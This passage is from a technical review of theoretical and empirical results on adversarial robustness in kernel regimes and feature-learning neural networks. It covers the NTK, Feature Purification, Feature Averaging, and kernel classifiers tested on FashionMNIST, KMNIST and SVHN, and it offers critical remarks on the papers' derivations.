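- The NTK model can reach WᵀC + CᵀW, where W holds the random initial weights and C is free. Once m is at least d, this includes every symmetric matrix.
- The random features model can reach only weighted sums of the m matrices wᵣwᵣᵀ, where wᵣ is the random weight vector of neuron r. A symmetric matrix has about d²/2 free entries, so these sums cover few of the possibilities.
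- Lazy training is the NTK model plus the function that the network computes at initialization.

Suppose there are 450 input dimensions, B has 45 eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest are 0, and the random weights favour no direction. The theory then gives these values:

| Model | Neurons | Error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| NTK | 45 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| NTK | 225 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
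| NTK | 450 | 0 | 1 |
| Random features | many times 450 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Error and slope add up to 1 in every row, which is the tradeoff that Dohmatob and Bietti emphasize. If A is the closest matrix to B that a model can reach, the model can also reach every positive multiple of A. A must therefore be perpendicular to the remaining error B − A, so ‖B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B − A‖² by the Pythagorean theorem. Dohmatob and Bietti state the tradeoff for the NTK only when B is a multiple of the identity, but this argument holds for every B. Their formula for the NTK's slope violates the tradeoff for other targets and seems to contain a mistake. In the second row, it would give 0.06 instead of 0.18.

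For random features with other activations, the sum approaches 1 only when the network is very wide compared with d. The slope then approaches α², where α measures how well the covariance of the random weights aligns with B. Weights drawn with a covariance proportional to B would give α = 1 and a perfect fit.

The tradeoff is less worrying than it sounds because no model in the table is steeper than the true function, and those with a gentle slope have learned less of it. Feature learning requires fewer neurons here, 45 compared with 450 in the kernel regime, but both models learn the same function and are equally robust.

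For lazy training, Dohmatob and Bietti report that the initial function leaves the error unchanged but adds its slope to the model's. These claims conflict for the best fit to unlimited data. If the network has at least d neurons, the error is zero, so the model equals the target f\* and must have the same slope. With fewer neurons, the NTK model can still represent the initial function exactly, so the best fit cancels it. The initial slope can remain when training stops early or when the data leave some directions unconstrained.

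### A task on which the NTK cannot be robust

On the quadratic task, kernel models are at a disadvantage only in width. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies a classification task where their disadvantage is much greater. The inputs follow a sparse coding model, which is commonly used for images and speech. Each input is a combination of about k of d perpendicular patterns of length 1, plus optional noise. The coefficients of the active patterns have random signs and lie between 1/√k and 1 in size. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of all d coefficients, with weights of similar size.

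When d = 10,000, k = 25, the active coefficients are ±0.2 and the weights are ±1, the weighted sum is typically about 1 in size. A linear classifier can compute it exactly, but an attacker can shift each of the 10,000 coefficients by 0.001 in the harmful direction. This perturbation has length 0.1 and changes the sum by 10.

A better classifier ignores every coefficient smaller than 0.1. The same attack then affects only the 25 active coefficients and changes the sum by 0.025. To change the sum by 1, the attacker now has to concentrate on the active patterns and use a perturbation of length about 0.2. In general, the linear classifier fails at an l2 budget of order 1/√d, while the thresholded one withstands any budget well below 1/√k.

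A ReLU neuron can apply the threshold if its weights point along a single pattern and its bias is negative. In the kernel regime, the weights stay close to random directions, so each neuron responds to a mixture of all d coefficients and cannot filter out the small ones separately. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the NTK model of their network, with any polynomial number of neurons, has a robust error of almost 50% or more, which is little or no better than guessing. This holds for every choice of the trainable weights, so adversarial training cannot reduce the error below that bound.

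The theorem shows that the NTK model fails under l∞ attacks with a perturbation limit of 1/k^100, whereas adversarially trained networks are robust at a limit of about 1/k^1.75. Raising the limit cannot lower the robust error, so the NTK model also fails at the limit the trained networks withstand.

The theorem's attack budget is so small that the result is hard to apply at realistic input dimensions. With a bias of zero, the NTK model includes the linear classifier, which an l∞ attack cannot fool if the budget is far below 1/d. The theorem can therefore hold only if its budget, 1/k¹⁰⁰, is at least about 1/d, which for k = 10 requires about 10¹⁰⁰ input dimensions. The printed definition of the kernel features also has a minus sign where the network's gradient has a plus. With the minus sign, the model would give x and −x the same label and could not classify even clean inputs, so the result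 is informative only with the plus. The argument about thresholds does not depend on these details, but for images of ordinary size it is an intuition rather than a proof.

### Feature learning without adversarial training

Learning the patterns is not enough for robustness on this task. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training produces many neurons of the form

(one pattern) + (k/d) × (a weighted sum of all the other patterns),

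up to constants and small powers of d. They call the second part a dense mixture. It arises because each gradient step moves the weights slightly in whatever direction correlates with the label, and the weighted sum of all the patterns always does.

The mixture has little effect on clean inputs. In the example, k/d is 0.0025, so the mixture adds about 0.0025 to a neuron's input. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the mixture adds 0.025, ten times as much, to many neurons at once. The harmful direction depends on the data and not on the random seed, so the same perturbation causes errors in independently trained networks. This also happens in kernel models of wide networks, but there the shared kernel causes it.

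Adversarial training removes the mixtures. It starts from the ordinary network and changes the weights by only a vanishing fraction of their size, and the resulting network is robust to every perturbation within the budget, even if training uses only one-step gradient attacks. The guaranteed improvement is small in the l2 case, since only a small power of k separates the budget at which the ordinary network fails from the budget the adversarially trained one withstands.

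On CIFAR-10, Allen-Zhu and Li observed a similar pattern in AlexNet and ResNet-34. Ordinary training moved most neurons' weights far from their initial directions, while subsequent adversarial training changed the directions only slightly. Adversarial training still raised the ResNet-34's robust accuracy under l2 attacks from 0% to over 42%.

### When gradient descent merges features

Feature learning can also discard information that a robust classifier needs. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies data in k clusters. The cluster centres are perpendicular to one another and have length √d, and each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise of about the same length. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, which have roughly equal numbers of clusters.

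A robust network could give every cluster its own neuron. They proved that gradient descent from a small initialization instead makes all neurons of a class point along the sum of that class's centres. At the start, each random neuron is active on some inputs from every cluster, so it receives a push towards all the centres of its class. Apart from an overall scale, the trained network is close to

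f(x) = max(s₊ · x, 0) − max(s₋ · x, 0),

where s₊ and s₋ are the sums of the positive and negative centres.

This network classifies clean inputs almost perfectly. At a positive centre, s₊ · x equals d and s₋ · x is zero. The vector s₊ − s₋ has length √(kd), so an attacker who moves the input a distance δ against it lowers the output by δ√(kd), and the output reaches zero at δ = √(d/k). With 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, this distance is 17.5, while the midpoint between two centres is 39 from each. The attack works because it removes a little of every positive centre from the input and adds a little of every negative one, although the input belongs to just one cluster.

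The kernel regime is more robust than the averaging network by at most a constant factor. When the two-layer ReLU kernel is fit to only the k centres, without the noise, each centre adds its own slope to the prediction, as with any perpendicular training inputs, and an attacker can use all the slopes together. For large k, the output at a positive centre reaches zero at a distance of about 2√(d/k). This is twice the distance for the averaging network, but as the number of clusters grows, both distances shrink at the same rate.

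Training on more detailed labels makes the network robust in this setting. When Li and colleagues trained the network to predict the cluster and then combined the cluster probabilities into two classes, gradient descent gave each cluster its own neurons. The resulting classifier withstands perturbations of order √d, the best possible order. Detailed labels alone do not guarantee this robustness. Li and colleagues also constructed a network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but is still fragile at a distance of order √(d/k), a solution that gradient descent avoids.

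The proof requires an input dimension of at least order k¹⁰, or ten billion for ten clusters if the constant is 1. In experiments, the same pattern appeared with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits and to separate five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. Networks trained with all ten labels were more robust to l2 PGD attacks on the two-class task than networks trained with two labels. This supports the idea that detailed labels improve robustness, but deep networks could also benefit from them for reasons other than averaging.

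### When ordinary features are enough

Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2024) obtained a more favourable result in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*. Apart from noise, the label in a multi-index model depends on the input x only through Ux, the vector of components of x along a few directions. They proved that a robust predictor also needs only Ux, provided that the attacker's perturbations are bounded in l2 norm and the other components of x are independent of both Ux and the label.

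The proof averages any predictor f over the irrelevant components, which gives a function h(Ux). Moving those components does not help an attacker against h. The proof then applies the best perturbation against h to f as well. For any given Ux, this perturbation is the same whatever the irrelevant components are, so the average squared error of f is at least the squared error of its average, h. The adversarial risk of h is therefore no higher than that of f.

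The argument requires an l2 budget. Under an l∞ budget, the strongest attack on h may also have to change irrelevant components, because moving every pixel by the full ε usually shifts the input partly outside the relevant directions.

This suggests a two-stage procedure in which ordinary training finds the relevant directions with the first layer, and adversarial training then adjusts the output layer. The second stage adversarially trains a model with fixed features, as in the kernel regime, but the features come from training instead of random initialization. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues show that the extra data needed for robustness does not grow with the input dimension. Adversarially training all layers from the start can do worse, since it may fail to find the relevant directions.

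The cluster data of Li and colleagues fit this theorem because the class depends only on the components along the k centres, and the noise in all other directions is independent. But the procedure requires the first layer to have some neurons pointing close to every direction in the relevant space. The averaging network's neurons point in only two directions, so no adjustment of the output layer can separate the individual clusters. Ordinary features are therefore good enough only if training finds all the relevant directions, rather than just the combinations that suffice for clean accuracy.

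The sparse-coding task falls outside the theorem for a different reason. Its labels depend on all d patterns, so the network has no small set of relevant directions to find. For this task, the first layer also needs adversarial training.

### Kernel classifiers against networks on images

Yadav and colleagues tested which regime is more robust on real images, a question that theorems about artificial data do not answer. They tested kernel classifiers on FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), QMNIST (digits) and, in less detail, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They attacked each model with 100 steps of PGD and with AutoPGD, and took the lower of the two accuracies. The architectures were fully connected networks, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and a much larger WideResNet.

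The table gives percent accuracy under PGD with an l∞ budget. The kernel classifier is ridge regression with the Laplacian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), where σ is a length scale. No model in the table was adversarially trained.

| Dataset and budget | WideResNet | LeNet | Laplacian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, clean | 93.6 | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| FashionMNIST, 8/255 | 0.0 | 26.9 | 66.3 |
| KMNIST, clean | 98.6 | 95.5 | 92.6 |
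| KMNIST, 8/255 | 95.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| KMNIST, 20/255 | 30.7 | 57.6 | 69.5 |
| QMNIST, clean | 99.5 | 98.9 | 98.2 |
| QMNIST, 8/255 | 98.3 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| QMNIST, 20/255 | 75.9 | 79.7 | 89.6 |

The gap of about 40 percentage points on FashionMNIST is among the largest in the multiclass tests. The largest gap in the binary tests, 70 points, also comes from FashionMNIST, where a Gaussian kernel classifier and a fully connected network were tested on distinguishing T-shirts from bags under perturbations of up to 20/255. The kernel's advantage depends on the strength of the attack. On KMNIST and QMNIST, the WideResNet was the most accurate model at 8/255, and the kernel led only under stronger attacks.

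The training loss mattered as much as the choice between kernel and network. On KMNIST with an attack budget of 40/255, a Gaussian kernel trained with the logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for the same type of kernel trained with the squared loss. The logistic kernel also beat an adversarially trained LeNet, which kept 28.0% but had been trained against attacks of only 16/255. The logistic kernel models usually had lower clean accuracy than the others.

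The kernels' advantage shrinks or disappears on harder or different data. Kernel classifiers beat fully connected networks on four of five binary CIFAR-10 tasks, by up to 4 points. Yadav and colleagues give conflicting accounts of LeNet on CIFAR-10, but in the more detailed one it matches the kernels under l2 attacks and beats them under l∞ attacks. They also tested three tabular datasets. The network was clearly more robust on Adult, a census dataset, and it beat kernel ridge regression at two of three attack budgets on a dataset of phishing websites, contrary to their summary.

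Random features models with a Gaussian kernel became more robust as the number of features grew. Yadav and colleagues think this casts doubt on Hassani and Javanmard's finding that extra features can harm robustness. However, both results can be correct, because Hassani and Javanmard's theory describes adversarially trained models with a linear true function, while the random features models had ordinary training on images.

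### Did the attacks work?

To check for gradient masking, Yadav and colleagues repeated the tests with SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients from the model. It nudges the image in random directions and estimates the gradient from the changes in loss. If SPSA lowers accuracy more than PGD does, the model's true gradients are misleading.

This happened with random features models that approximate the Laplacian kernel. On KMNIST at 8/255, one such model had 84.6% accuracy under PGD and 30.1% under SPSA. These models draw their frequencies at random from a distribution with very heavy tails, so their output can oscillate too quickly for the local gradient to be useful. PGD was the stronger attack on all the other models, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that those models' gradients were not masked.

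The check is weaker than this conclusion suggests. SPSA used only 16 or 32 random directions per estimate on images with 784 pixels, and it was often much less effective than PGD, so it could miss many adversarial examples. On KMNIST at 40/255, for example, the Laplacian kernel classifier kept 61.4% accuracy under SPSA and 13.5% under PGD. Both attacks can also fail when a kernel has a short length scale, because the kernel is nearly flat far from the training data, and gradients and loss differences there are tiny. Attacks designed for kernel classifiers might lower the accuracies in the table.

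### Adding feature learning to a kernel

Recursive Feature Machines provide a more direct test of feature learning because they start from an ordinary kernel and change it in steps. The kernel measures distances after multiplying the inputs by the square root of a matrix M, which is initially the identity. After each round of kernel regression, the algorithm replaces M by the average outer product of the model's input gradients,

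M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

If the mean squared slope is 4 along one direction and 0.01 along another, the next kernel stretches inputs by a factor of 2 along the first and shrinks them to a tenth along the second. This makes the model more sensitive to changes along directions that affect its predictions.

Yadav and colleagues found that Recursive Feature Machines kept most of the original kernel's robustness, but that further rounds tended to reduce it, especially with the Laplacian kernel. Their SVHN results with a Gaussian kernel illustrate the exchange:

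| l∞ budget | Original kernel | After feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.6 | 82.5 |
| 1/255 | 58.2 | 71.1 |
| 2/255 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| 4/255 | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| 8/255 | 34.4 | 21.3 |

Feature learning raised clean accuracy by 20 points and still helped under the smallest attacks, but it made the classifier worse against attacks of 4/255 or larger. This is probably because stretching a steep direction also magnifies perturbations along it.

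Shrinking irrelevant directions can instead improve robustness. In a multi-index model, the gradients of a good predictor lie almost entirely in the relevant directions, so M removes most of the irrelevant ones, which a robust predictor does not need. On the phishing data, the Recursive Feature Machine had 63.5% accuracy at the smallest budget, compared with 31.1% for kernel ridge regression and 42.0% for the network. On the Adult data, however, it was the least robust of the three.

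### Adversarial training with derivatives of the kernel

Yadav and colleagues also developed an approximate form of adversarial training for kernels. Since an l∞ attack can shift the output by about ε times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, they penalize that sum. For two classes with labels ±1, the method minimizes

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ))) + ε Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2) ‖f‖²,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values and ‖f‖ is the RKHS norm. This is an upper bound on the worst-case loss to first order in ε, and it is convex in f.

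The solution now includes the kernel's derivatives at the training inputs as well as the kernel functions themselves: f(x) = Σᵢ [αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + βᵢ · ∇K(x, xᵢ)], where the gradient is with respect to xᵢ. The extra terms let the model adjust its slope at a training input separately from its value. The kernel is still fixed, but the method can produce functions that reweighting the kernel values alone cannot.

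On KMNIST, a Gaussian kernel classifier trained this way with a budget of 16/255 had 88.4% clean accuracy and kept 82.4% under attacks of 20/255. Training with ten classes took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary training. With more than two classes, the method restricts the coefficients to save memory, and the problem is then no longer convex. The theory requires a twice-differentiable kernel, which excludes the Laplacian kernel and the NTK of a ReLU network.

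### Is the Laplacian kernel a fair stand-in for the NTK?

Yadav and colleagues did not test an NTK, so the relevance of their results depends on how similar their kernels are to one. The Laplacian kernel is very close to the NTK of a ReLU network in that both have a kink where the two inputs coincide. The kink determines how rough the functions in each kernel's RKHS can be. In d dimensions, the RKHS of the Laplacian kernel is a Sobolev space of order (d + 1)/2, the same order that Hou and colleagues use for the ReLU NTK. The Gaussian kernel's RKHS is much smaller and contains only infinitely smooth functions.

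Yadav and colleagues compared the robustness of kernels from the Matérn family, which runs from the Laplacian to the Gaussian. Contrary to expectation, smoother kernels were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, while FashionMNIST showed no clear pattern. If only smoothness mattered, the NTK would therefore be among the more robust kernels.

However, two kernels with the same function space can have very different interpolants for a finite dataset. The Laplacian kernel has an adjustable length scale σ, and when σ is small, distant training inputs have almost no influence on a prediction. If unit-length training inputs are perpendicular to each other and to a test input, each adds a slope of about 0.014 to the prediction at the test input when σ = 0.25. With the two-layer ReLU NTK, each adds a slope of 0.5, and an attacker can combine these slopes. The Laplacian kernel can therefore avoid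 a source of vulnerability that is built into the NTK.

The experiments fit this explanation, since shorter length scales generally made the Laplacian classifiers more robust under strong attacks, often with some loss of clean accuracy. Tsilivis and Kempe, and separately Fu and Wang, found low robust accuracy for actual NTKs, but they used other datasets. Testing both kernels on the same images with the same attacks would show how much the length scale matters. Until then, the results for Laplacian kernels are weak evidence about the NTK.

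### Robust kernels and the theory of interpolation

Yadav and colleagues remark that interpolating or nearly interpolating the training data may be compatible with robustness, since kernel ridge regression nearly fits its training data. This seems to contradict the theorems in which an interpolant's adversarial risk diverges, but those theorems assume conditions that differ in several ways.

Those theorems require noisy labels and, in fixed dimension, training inputs that the attacker's perturbations can reach. Most labels in these image datasets are correct, and a perturbation budget of 8/255 is usually too small to turn one training image into another.

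The models also had ridge penalties, so they did not fit the labels exactly. With the Laplacian kernel, stronger penalties lowered clean accuracy but could improve accuracy under large perturbations on FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST. They brought no consistent benefit on SVHN. The improvements agree with the theory, which favors regularization. A direct test of the theory would add wrong labels to the training set and compare the robust accuracy of a model that fits them exactly with that of a model with a well-chosen penalty.
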